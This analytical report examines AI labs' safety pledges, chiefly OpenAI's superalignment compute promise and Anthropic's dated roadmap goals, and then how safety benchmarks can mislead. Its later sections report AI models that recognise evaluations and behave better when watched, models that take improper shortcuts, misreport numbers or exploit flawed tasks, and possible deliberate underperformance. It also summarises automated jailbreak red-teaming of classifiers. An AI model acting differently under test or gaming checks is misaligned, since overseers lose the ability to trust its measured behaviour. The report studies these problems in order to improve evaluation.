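The team lasted about ten months. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had dissolved the team and moved its members into other research groups. Leike wrote on X that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Fortune then reported, citing about half a dozen anonymous people who knew the team's work, that it never received the share of compute it was promised and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused its requests for chips. The claim is credible but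 unconfirmed, since the sources were anonymous and OpenAI does not appear to have published its own figure.

Even an auditor with full access would have struggled to judge whether OpenAI had kept its compute pledge. OpenAI did not explain whether "secured" included chips on order, or how it would spread the compute over the four years. The pledge also covered only 20 percent of the compute secured by July 2023, regardless of later growth. If OpenAI had 100 units then and 1,000 units three years later, it could honour the pledge with 20 units, or 2 percent of the later total. For the research goal, OpenAI said that a solution would have to convince other researchers, but it named no judges and no procedure. The four years end in July 2027, so the deadline has not passed, but the team responsible for meeting it no longer exists.

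### A roadmap in place of a promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company called it "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Under this version, Anthropic promises to delay its most capable models only in narrower circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors. It argues that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace.

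The old pledge was weaker than many people thought. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, points out that the pledge had an escape clause that applied if competitors did not adopt similar safeguards. Williams and Freund already doubted that Anthropic would pause. But a commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalls Anthropic employees describing the policy as an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to.

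The new policy introduced the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of dated goals for security, safeguards against misuse, alignment and government policy. Anthropic says these goals are "not hard commitments". It promises to grade its progress openly, keep past versions available and try not to weaken goals just because it cannot meet them. It must also discuss changes and missed goals in its Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. The public roadmap leaves out some sensitive details, but full-time employees, the board and a trust that helps oversee the company can read the full version.

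### The record so far

Anthropic (2026) publishes its current goals with a log of changes. The company's *Previous goals* (2026) archive records the wording and dates of goals it has closed or substantially changed. The table combines both sources. Anthropic set eight of these goals in February, the secure-environment and provable-inference goals in April, and the last two in October.

| Goal | First date | Later changes | Anthropic's verdict | Evidence offered |
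|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start one to three "moonshot" security projects | 1 April 2026 | None | Achieved, in an update of 2 April | Descriptions of the two projects it chose |
| Write a report on data retention | 1 April 2026 | None, and Anthropic set no successor goal | Achieved on 29 March | A statement that the internal report exists |
| Complete phase 1 of a secure research environment | 15 May 2026 | Anthropic moved it to 30 September | "Broadly achieved" | A short description |
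| Build a prototype of "provable inference" | 30 September 2026 | Anthropic renamed it "inference verification" | Achieved | A short description, including one glitch it caught |
| Publish a roadmap for policymakers | 1 July 2026 | None | Achieved, in an update of 8 July | The published framework |
| Uphold Claude's Constitution | 1 October 2026 | Anthropic reworded it on 10 July and retired it on 19 October | No overall verdict | A summary, system cards and Risk Reports |
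| Beat outside red-teamers | 1 January 2027 | None | Achieved on 6 October 2026 | Summary results of 24 comparisons |
| Automate investigations of attacks | 1 January 2027 | None | Open | None yet |
| Move toward "eyes on everything" monitoring of AI development | 1 January 2027 | None | Open | None yet |
| Improve security across the company | 1 July 2027 | Anthropic added two areas on 19 October | Open | None yet |
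| Propose a policy on embedded evaluators | 15 December 2026 | None | Open on 24 November | None yet |
| Propose a policy on the pace of AI development | 15 January 2027 | None | Open on 24 November | None yet |

Anthropic has closed seven goals. It judged that it had achieved six, retired one, and recorded none as missed.

### The goals that Anthropic met

The goal for red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, has the best evidence. Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that screen conversations with Claude, to block help with biological and chemical weapons, and it pays outsiders who find ways around them, called jailbreaks. It set out to develop an internal method at least as good at finding jailbreaks as all those outsiders combined. It compared an automated system with the bounty programmes it had run between 20 April and 11 September, using the same eight questions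 against three generations of classifier. In the 24 comparisons, the automated system beat the best human entry 23 times and tied once. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the human contests ran for weeks or months.

This is a strong result on a test that Anthropic had written down eight months earlier, but it is narrower than the goal, which covered chemical as well as biological weapons. The 24 comparisons reuse eight questions, so they provide less evidence than 24 separate tests would. Beating the best human entry on each question also doesn't show whether the system found as wide a range of weaknesses as hundreds of people did. Anthropic did not identify in its summary who scored the entries, and had yet to publish the fuller account it promised. The comparison measures the strength of the attack, so it gives little indication of how well the classifiers protect people.

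The data-retention goal was easier. Anthropic stores no data from some customers' conversations, which protects their privacy but makes misuse harder to detect. It promised an internal report on whether changing its data-retention rules would improve its safeguards, and completed the report three days early. It then had six weeks to set a new goal or announce that it would not. On 5 May it announced that it would not, because it was already working on a major data-retention project and other internal processes would keep that project moving. Anthropic could have broken this follow-up promise only by staying silent. It can likewise meet its goal on the pace of AI development by publishing either a proposal or its reasons for not making one.

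The roadmap for policymakers is the only completed goal whose product anyone can read in full. Anthropic (2026) published it as the *Advanced AI Framework*, dated June, so the company probably met the July deadline. Anyone can confirm that the document exists, but people disagree about its merits. Anthropic later turned the framework's ideas into a draft federal bill, and thezvi, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, objected to the terms on which the bill would override state laws. Anthropic's head of federal affairs accepted that this part needed changes.

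### Moved, renamed and retired

The secure research environment was a small-scale trial of how Anthropic's staff would work under extreme security, with isolated networks and matching physical controls. Phase 1 was to list the necessary components and do a preliminary analysis of costs and timelines. Ten days before the deadline, Anthropic postponed it by four and a half months so that staff could work on broader security improvements. That may have been the right decision, but the broader goal kept its date of July 2027, so outsiders cannot tell what the extra effort achieved.

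In October Anthropic reported that it had made the inventory and built prototype environments to measure lost productivity, but had not focused on matching physical controls. A strict grader might still pass Phase 1, because only the description of the wider project mentioned physical controls, but would want to see the analysis of costs and timelines first. The phrase "broadly achieved" covers both questions, so a reader can't tell which part fell short.

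Provable inference was meant to mark a model's outputs so that Anthropic could prove which set of weights produced them. This would help reveal whether an attacker had secretly altered or replaced the model. Anthropic built a prototype that runs on its live systems and began signing all its internal token traffic. It then changed the name to "inference verification", explaining that the old name suggested only one of several ways to get high assurance. This is a reasonable technical point, but the April goal used the word "provably", and Anthropic widened the description in the same update where it declared success. An outside grader would have had to decide whether the prototype met the original wording.

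The alignment goal had the least clear-cut outcome. It had several parts, so readers can compare what was promised with what happened. In Claude's Constitution, Anthropic sets out the character and principles it wants its models to have.

| What Anthropic planned | What it reported on 19 October |
|---|---|
| Keep the public Constitution up to date | Done |
| Check a representative sample of training data and rewards against it | Done at first, then no longer routine because the check found nothing new |
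| Assess the alignment of new models | Done for all assessed models |
| Use interpretability to learn more than behaviour alone reveals | Interpretability evidence appears in all recent system cards |
| Thoroughly red-team its arguments that models are aligned | Done, but less extensively than intended |

Two of these entries need more evidence. A check that finds nothing may be redundant or may be unable to detect the problem, and planting bad examples in the data would show which. Interpretability evidence can appear in every system card without adding anything to behavioural tests, and adding something was the harder part of the promise.

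In July Anthropic had also changed the deadline for updating the public document. The 90-day limit originally ran from an internal update, but now runs from the deployment of a model trained on the new text. Anthropic called this a clarification, but it gives the company more time because deployment can come much later.

After the October retirement, the roadmap had no dated alignment goal, although Dario Amodei had separately set a 2027 goal for interpretability. Anthropic still promises to keep the Constitution current, and its wider policy calls for alignment assessments. But the lack of a dated alignment goal is badly timed, because the company thinks its systems could plausibly automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. It plans to publish more about which alignment goals would be most effective.

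### The goal due on 15 December

Anthropic aims to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments can support deeper access for independent evaluators. It still listed the goal as open on 24 November, and no proposal appears to have come out by then. The goal should be fairly easy to judge because Anthropic specified that the proposal must cover how to fund evaluators, what access they need and how to protect their independence.

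The January goal on pace may be harder to meet in substance. In September, the head of the federal affairs team said Amodei's ideas on pacing were so new that the company was still working out whether and how to turn them into policy language.

### What outsiders could tell

Anthropic's success rate depends on the counting rule. Anthropic's own verdict, which uses revised dates, is that it achieved six of the seven closed goals (86 percent). Using the original dates, it achieved five (71 percent), because the secure environment was late. The moonshot launch may also have been a day late, since Anthropic announced it on 2 April. Outsiders can fully confirm the completion of only one goal, the policy roadmap (14 percent), though they can check parts of the alignment goal in published documents.

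Most of the goals that Anthropic met on time were to write a document or build a first version of something. The most open-ended goal ended with no verdict on whether it was met. Seven goals at one company are too few to establish a pattern, and the easy goals may have had early deadlines.

The archive is the system's best feature because it lets readers compare the old and new wording. When the main page gave the secure-environment deadline as 15 September, the log confirmed that the correct date was 30 September. There is also some outside confirmation of the dates, since the six that thezvi listed soon after the launch in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* match Anthropic's records.

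Anthropic has been more direct about failures in the past. Its page of policy updates includes an October 2024 review that lists four shortfalls in its first year under the old policy (Anthropic, 2026). One was a set of evaluations that finished three days late. Anthropic could hardly avoid admitting this, because the policy had set an exact interval of three months. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work.

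### Whether revisable goals do anything

Anthropic justifies the roadmap mainly as a forcing function, meaning that it compels an organisation to do work it would otherwise put off. Safety work often needs help from departments that have other priorities, and a public goal shows them all that the leadership wants the work done. Anthropic (2026) credits the earlier policy with stronger defences against jailbreaks, partly because the company had to develop better classifiers to comply.

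Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, thinks such goals work best when they are ambitious but achievable. The old policy's later requirements seemed so far out of reach that staff could either gamble on unlikely solutions or make small improvements and hope for more time. He expects public embarrassment, annoyed managers and performance reviews to provide enough pressure without the threat of a pause.

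Karnofsky also argues that companies need room to learn. The old security standard led Anthropic to concentrate on a few measures, such as limiting how fast data could leave its network, perhaps at the expense of many duller improvements. And because a dangerous capability could have triggered a pause, the company was under great pressure to conclude that a model did not have it. Karnofsky does not think this led to unreasonable judgements, but he wanted to remove the pressure. Both problems are examples of Goodhart's law, and a funder who attached a large payment to a company's goal could recreate them.

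Critics reply that a company isn't bound by a goal it can change. thezvi calls the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments" and notes that it contains no mechanism to stop a release. The policy then depends entirely on trusting Anthropic's leaders. Karnofsky answers that revising the policy is harder than it looks, since he spent about a year getting version 3.0 adopted. That is a fair point about the policy as a whole but not about the roadmap, whose log has 12 entries on six dates between April and October.

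Williams and Freund take a middle position. They first disliked the new policy, then decided that openly dropping a pledge was better than keeping one that Anthropic would not follow. They value the roadmap because it makes the company's plans concrete, but object that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. They wanted firmer promises, such as a minimum number of staff for each goal. They published their assessment before any of the deadlines had passed, so they could not consider whether Anthropic met them.

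The critics are right that the goals are not binding. Anthropic moved one, renamed another and retired a third, with no visible penalty beyond having to explain the changes. It is harder to tell whether the goals led to any work, because nobody knows what Anthropic would have done without them. The company's decision on data retention is slight evidence against the idea that dated goals lead to work, since it concluded that another one would not help. But even goals that are not binding can be useful to outsiders. Without the roadmap, they would not know that Anthropic had done less alignment red-teaming than it intended.

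### Rules for a goal that others can judge

A funder could keep most of the flexibility and still get a more reliable record. On the day it sets a goal, the company should deposit the exact wording, including any details it keeps from the public, with an outside body. Anthropic's archive is good, but Anthropic controls it, and nobody outside can check whether the redacted parts have changed. The company should also state what evidence it will provide for each goal, and to whom.

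The company should also give the probability that it will meet each goal. Anthropic expresses its confidence in words. It was "highly confident" of launching the moonshots and writing the data-retention report, and it did both. It had "moderate confidence" in the red-teaming goal, which it met early, and in much of the alignment goal, which it retired. Outsiders can't score these phrases the way they could score numerical probabilities. If a company gave 20 goals a 60 percent chance each, it should meet about 12. If it reported meeting all 20, it probably chose easy goals, underrated its chances or graded itself generously.

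Someone outside the company should grade these goals, and should be chosen before the work begins. Anthropic's policy already provides for an outside review about once a year, but limits it to whether the company followed its main procedures, so a reviewer could confirm that the roadmap exists without checking whether the prototype works. A better model is the company's arrangement with METR, whose embedded staff can publish findings that Anthropic may redact but not veto, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over evaluators' publications as recently as 5 October, though Anthropic disputes that this is true of all its discussions.

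Changes to goals need their own rule. A company might be allowed to revise a goal until 60 days before the deadline, if it gives a reason and keeps the old version on record. After that, the grader would score the original wording before the company could move, rename or retire the goal. Under this rule, the grader would have marked the secure environment goal as missed in May and treated the September version as a new goal. It would have graded the alignment goal on 1 October, probably as "partly met", and Anthropic could still have retired that goal afterwards.

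Stricter grading could push companies towards easier goals, so a funder should not pay according to how many goals they meet. It would be safer to fund the grader, require the company to cooperate, and let the grader record when a company had a good reason for missing a goal, as may have been true of the delay in May.

These examples don't show that a company's goal can last for decades. Anthropic's longest goal runs for about 16 months, and OpenAI disbanded the team behind its four-year pledge within the first year. A funder with a longer horizon would do better to ask for a series of goals, each lasting a year or two and all scored by the same outside body, than to rely on one goal with a distant deadline.

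## Statistical evidence of safety-washing

Many safety benchmarks measure something other than safety, and an outside grader can check a company's score without noticing. In a large 2024 study, about half of the safety benchmarks mostly tracked how capable a model was, so a developer could raise its safety score just by training a bigger model.

### From a forum post to a statistic

The word safety-washing is modelled on greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate how much they do for the environment. Scholl (2022) proposed the term in *Safetywashing* for similar behaviour in AI, though one reader remembered hearing it in AI ethics circles in 2018. His example of greenwashing was the oil company Chevron's two-acre butterfly preserve in California, which Chevron spends far more on advertising than on maintaining. He expected that as AI safety attracted more money and attention, more people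 would present their projects as safety work.

A second forum post, *beware safety washing*, defined the practice as misleading people into thinking that a product is safe or that a company prioritises safety. For instance, a company might publicise its safety team while giving it little power. One reader objected that greenwashing is easier to identify, because people can measure a company's carbon emissions, whereas nobody knows the correct approach to AI safety. People could therefore use the accusation against anyone who disagrees with them about which research matters.

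In reply to Scholl, the researcher Dan Hendrycks recommended a questionnaire in which authors explain how their paper reduces catastrophic risk. Another reader expected people to treat it as a box-ticking exercise. Two years later, Hendrycks co-authored *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024), which shares its title with Scholl's post and uses the term for presenting progress in capability as progress in safety. The paper measures how closely scores on each safety benchmark correlate with general capability.

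A high correlation doesn't show that anyone lied. Ren and colleagues suggest that companies publish correlated scores to look responsible, that researchers describe capability work as safety work to win grants, and that people label anything from a well-known safety team as safety research. The first two can involve deliberate misrepresentation, but the third doesn't require bad faith. A funder rarely has to determine the motive, because it can ask a developer to name its safety metrics before training a model, which prevents the developer from choosing flattering ones afterwards.

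### How to measure the overlap with capability

The method has three steps.

1. Make a table of scores with a row for each model and a column for each capability benchmark. Rescale each column to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no benchmark dominates because its scores are more spread out.
2. Combine the columns into one capability score for each model. A technique called principal component analysis finds the weights that make the models' totals differ as much as possible (the squares of the weights must add up to 1). This combination is the first principal component.
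3. Rank the models by capability score and again by safety score, then calculate Spearman's rank correlation between the two rankings.

If no models tie, the correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. In this invented example, two neighbours swap places.

| Model | Capability score | Rank | Safety score | Rank | d² |
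|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.1 | 1 | 88 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1.4 | 2 | 79 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 0.2 | 3 | 83 | 2 | 1 |
| D | −1.5 | 4 | 70 | 4 | 0 |
| E | −3.2 | 5 | 64 | 5 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 2, so

ρ = 1 − 6 × 2 / (5 × 24) = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9.

The rank correlation is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when they are opposite. Five models are too few for a firm conclusion, because 5 of their 120 possible orders give a correlation of 0.9 or more, so chance alone would produce such a result about 4 percent of the time.

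### Which safety benchmarks tracked capability

Ren and colleagues applied the method to 26 chat models, trained to follow instructions, and separately to 27 base models without that training. They used 12 capability benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. Among the chat models, the first principal component accounted for 71 percent of the variation in scores, so a single number describes most of the differences between them. The main results cover about 20 safety measures for language models. The table shows some of these results for chat models, with every score set so that higher is safer.

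| Benchmark | What a good score requires | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answering questions about long texts (used in research on supervising AI) | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
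| Calibration error | Being as confident as accuracy justifies | 0.20 |
| GCG | Resisting automatically generated jailbreaks | −0.28 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful or power-seeking choices in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer the user prefers | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

The calibration figure is a correlation with accuracy on one capability benchmark, not with the combined score. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with each other. Ren and colleagues treat correlations below 0.4 as low.

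WMDP's negative result follows from its design. It tests dangerous knowledge and reverses the score, so models with more of that knowledge score lower. The sycophancy result is more informative, because there is no obvious reason for more capable models to be more likely to tell users what they want to hear.

The choice of formula can matter as much as the choice of property. Researchers often measure calibration with the Brier score, where lower is better. For a model that always states the same confidence, it equals

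(accuracy − confidence)² + accuracy × (1 − accuracy).

A model that is right 60 percent of the time and assigns 60 percent confidence to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score is 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. A model that is right 90 percent of the time and always assigns 100 percent confidence is overconfident, yet it gets a better score of 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10. The first term measures calibration error, while the second rewards accuracy whether or not the model is calibrated. Across the chat models, calibration as measured by the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy. Without the second term, the correlation fell to 0.20.

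### What a high correlation means for a budget

Ren and colleagues advise safety researchers to concentrate on problems that will remain, or get worse, as models grow. More truthful models are worth having, but if companies will produce them anyway while improving their products, a foundation that pays for a higher TruthfulQA score may be funding progress that would have happened without it.

This advice is a sound warning against paying for raw scores, but the correlation supports less than people might infer from it. If a new training method added ten points to every model's safety score, a safety funder would have what it wanted, but the correlation would not change because the models would keep the same ranks. The correlation also does not show that capability caused the safer behaviour, because companies that can afford larger models can also afford more safety training. Eight of the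 26 chat models are different sizes of one model, Qwen1.5, which helps to isolate the effect of size but leaves far fewer than 26 independent cases.

A low correlation is even harder to interpret. A benchmark that assigned random scores would have a correlation with capability near zero, so a funder who rewarded low correlations would be rewarding noise. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation is weak evidence of a benchmark's quality. Successful safety work could also raise the correlation. Ren and colleagues hope that researchers will find techniques that make safety improve with scale, but once companies adopted one, work on the property it improved would no longer qualify for funding under this criterion. That might be the right decision, provided nobody concluded that the original research had been safety-washing.

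There is also a dispute about which benchmarks belong on the list. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, had a correlation of 0.78. Its creators wanted hard questions for experiments in which people supervise an AI that knows more than they do. These experiments compare methods of supervision, so GPQA can still be useful for them even though stronger models answer more of its questions correctly. Ren and colleagues reply that, in practice, researchers have used benchmarks like this to develop methods that simply help models answer more questions correctly.

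A safety property that improves reliably with scale may still be inadequate when a dangerous capability arrives. Its correlation with scale can also change. TruthfulQA, for example, appeared to follow scale less closely among weaker models. A long-term funder could therefore use the correlation to decide which targets to examine more closely, but should not use it to decide payment.

### Later studies of benchmark validity

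The largest follow-up, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), supports part of the original finding. It tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety, and analysed the 48 that gave usable rankings. Benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability than with each other. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the correlation was strongly negative, so more capable models tended to do worse. The broad findings held for models released before October 2024 and for later ones.

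Desai and colleagues also found that benchmarks described as measuring the same safety property often rank models differently, which the original study had not examined. For refusal and bias, the correlations between benchmarks were frequently near or below zero. Two benchmarks were more likely to agree if both used an AI model to grade written answers than if both were described as measuring the same property. If a funder set a target for "bias", the model that scored best could therefore depend on which benchmark the funder chose.

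Accuracy on the BBQ bias benchmark seems to measure reasoning. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym, and the model must say who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might one that reasons badly. BBQ accuracy tracked reasoning benchmarks more closely than other bias benchmarks, and it is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new model.

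Weak agreement does not always mean a test is bad. Desai and colleagues compare safety to the Apgar score for newborns, which adds up five signs that need not rise and fall together. A model could protect private data well and still be easy to trick into helping a criminal. In that case a funder needs separate targets, because an average would hide the weakness.

Scores for AI agents have similar problems. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined four benchmarks on up to 22 models. In one, R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and decides whether each is unsafe. Because 52.7 percent of the records are unsafe, a program that always answered "unsafe" would score

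2 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527) = 0.69

on the main measure. That is higher than five of the 21 real models scored, although the program would never clear a harmless record.

Two correlations in the study shrank sharply when more models were included, which shows the risk of relying on small samples. With seven models, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between clearing harmless records on R-Judge and refusing to carry out harmful tasks on another benchmark, AgentHarm. This looked like a trade-off between two kinds of safety, but with 18 models the correlation was 0.02. The correlation between clearing harmless records and general knowledge fell from 0.85 with nine models to 0.16 with 20.

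Ren and colleagues used more models, but their weaker results need the same caution. By a standard approximation, a correlation of 0.8 among 26 independent models has a 95 percent range of about 0.6 to 0.9, so the strong results are probably real. A correlation of −0.28 has a range of about −0.6 to 0.1, too wide to show whether resistance to jailbreaks falls with capability or is unrelated to it. The true ranges are wider because many of the models are related. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of 40 benchmarks, gives some evidence that resistance falls with capability, citing preliminary reports that more capable agents are easier to attack or misbehave more.

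Even a benchmark that measures its chosen property well may leave out most of the risk. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81 percent tested only risks that people already understood. Just two tested for wholly unforeseen behaviour. 79 percent used a pass rate or an equivalent as their only or main result, and only 36 benchmarks distinguished harms by severity. When a benchmark ignores severity, a developer could halve a model's failure rate by fixing the trivial failures and leaving the dangerous ones.

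### Four forms of Goodhart's law

A measure can fail for several reasons, each needing a different remedy. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four forms of the law.

| Form | What goes wrong | Example from a safety target |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | A score is partly luck, so the highest scorer is usually lucky as well as good | A funder picks the best of 20 auditing tools, which then does worse on new models |
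| Extremal | The measure follows the goal over the usual range but not at the extremes | A model refuses every harmful request because it refuses almost everything |
| Causal | The measure and the goal go together, but raising the measure does not raise the goal | Open organisations report more incidents, so a funder sets a quota for reports and gets more paperwork |
| Adversarial | Somebody with other aims exploits the measure | A developer relabels ordinary computer security as safety research to meet a spending quota |

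The regressional form can occur without bad behaviour. Suppose that 20 auditing tools each find half of all planted faults, and a funder tests each tool on 50 models. Each score would typically be off by 7 percentage points by chance, and the highest of the 20 scores would be about 63 percent on average. The winning tool would therefore appear 13 points better than it really was. Testing it again on new models would expose the error.

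Desai and colleagues found that models which refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones, which supports the refusal example. A target should therefore limit both compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones. Safety-washing by training a larger model is mostly a causal failure, because extra capability can raise the score without changing the property it is supposed to represent. The English hospitals' practice of keeping patients waiting in ambulances was an adversarial case, and retesting would not have helped because the managers would have done the same thing again.

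### Models that recognise a test

An AI system can invalidate a measure without its developer's help if it recognises a test and behaves differently as a result. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness", and it is now common. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports a replication on 37 open models from seven families. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a simple classifier that uses a model's internal activity to distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones. It scored above 0.7 in all six models studied, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

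Recognising a test does not necessarily change what a model does. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which models that said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise would. But there is also direct evidence that it can. According to *The Evaluation Differential* (2026), OpenAI and Apollo, a research group, found that suppressing a model's reasoning about its situation increased covert misbehaviour, while adding thoughts about being tested reduced it. In an earlier Anthropic experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, bad behaviour also reappeared once researchers suppressed the model's recognition of tests.

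The newest figures come from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.2, cited in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). Interpretability tools read the model's internal activity during automated audits, and a judge decided whether awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice. The judge found that it had in 43 percent of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5. These audits use staged situations, so the figures do not apply to ordinary use, and they depend on the judge's reading of imperfect tools. cheema mainly objects that Anthropic reports little about whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

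A small experiment on a related model suggests that the effect can be large. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested Claude Fable 5.2 on a task with a tempting but improper shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34 percent of attempts, but in only 7 percent when the prompt began with a line identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57 to 53 percent.

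Fable 5.2 also averaged a cheating rate of about 10 percent across peralice's whole benchmark, compared with about 30 percent for Opus 5.5. This looked like a major improvement in honesty, but the model had misreported the numbers used in some of its solutions and exploited a flawed task from another benchmark. peralice did the work in a couple of days, measured the effect of the added line on only one task, and calls the results very tentative. They need replication, but they show how a model could meet a behavioural target while its conduct elsewhere improved much less.

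The effect on a target is easy to calculate. Let r be the share of tests that a model recognises. If it misbehaves at rate u when it does not recognise a test and at rate v when it does, then

measured rate = (1 − r)u + rv.

Take 34 percent for u and 7 percent for v. A model that recognises 30 percent of tests has a measured rate of about 26 percent. If its successor recognises 90 percent, the measured rate falls to about 10 percent although behaviour in real use has not changed. A funder who had asked for misbehaviour to fall by half would pay out. (The recognition rates are invented, and the 34 percent may already include some attempts in which Fable recognised the test unaided.)

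Recognising a test can also make a model look less safe than it is. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), which tests how well leading models recognise evaluations, notes that a model may behave badly in a simulation because it realises that its actions have no consequences. A model might also hide dangerous abilities by doing worse on purpose. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic has warned that its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. At least one outside evaluator has declined to judge a model's alignment because the model seemed to know it was being tested.

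A target based on behaviour should therefore include the difference in results between matched tests with and without a clue that the model is being tested. A gap of 27 points, as in the Fable experiment, should void the result. A small gap is less conclusive, because the model may have recognised both versions as tests. Random samples of real use, such as those suggested for checking incident registers, avoid the artificial setting but can miss rare failures.

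### Which defences have evidence behind them

**Outside graders** are the best-supported option, although the evidence comes from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Esther Duflo and colleagues, describes a two-year field experiment in Gujarat, India. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. In the experiment, some factories instead received randomly assigned auditors, who were paid from a central pool and whose readings other inspectors sometimes checked. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. This suggests that goals a company now grades itself would be graded more reliably by someone it neither chose nor paid, but the trial changed several things at once, so it does not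 show that independence alone would be enough. An independent grader who used BBQ accuracy would also still be measuring reasoning.

**Hidden test sets** address the narrower problem of developers training on the test questions, deliberately or by accident. Hugh Zhang and colleagues showed this problem in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) by writing new questions to match a popular public benchmark. Some models' accuracy fell by up to 8 percent on the new set, while many leading models showed little sign of the problem. ARC's estimation contest used private networks for the same purpose. Secrecy does not stop a model from recognising the style of a test, nor does it prevent a score from rising with capability.

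**Rotating measures** have only indirect support. Ren and colleagues found that scores on fixed collections of difficult examples tended to track capability, while scores on attacks generated afresh against a model did not. For image classifiers, the correlation with capability was 0.98 for a fixed set and −0.42 for a fresh attack. The two kinds of test also differ in other ways, so this evidence is suggestive at best. Rotation also has a drawback for a programme that lasts decades, because a new test interrupts the trend data. A funder can reduce this problem by running both the old and new tests on the same models for a year.

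**Reporting safety scores net of capability** means comparing a model's safety score with the score that its capability predicts. If models of similar ability average 70 on a safety test and a new model scores 78, its developer can claim eight points of safety progress rather than 78. This addresses the problem that Ren and colleagues found, but they doubt that people will stick to it. Researchers testing image classifiers on blurred or noisy pictures once used such adjusted scores, but later work went back to raw ones. Ren and colleagues therefore prefer measures with the adjustment built in, such as calibration error. Adjusted scores also create a new way to cheat, since a developer could make its model look safer by having it do badly on the capability tests.

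There is no direct evidence that **expiry dates** work in AI, but there is a good reason to use them. Desai and colleagues had to discard four of their 56 benchmarks because the models' scores had bunched together near the top. Models would have kept meeting a target based on one of those benchmarks, even though it no longer distinguished between them. With an expiry date, a funder has to decide whether a measure still works. A company could also use the date as an excuse to drop an embarrassing measure, so the grader should first score it under the old rules, as with a company's own goals.
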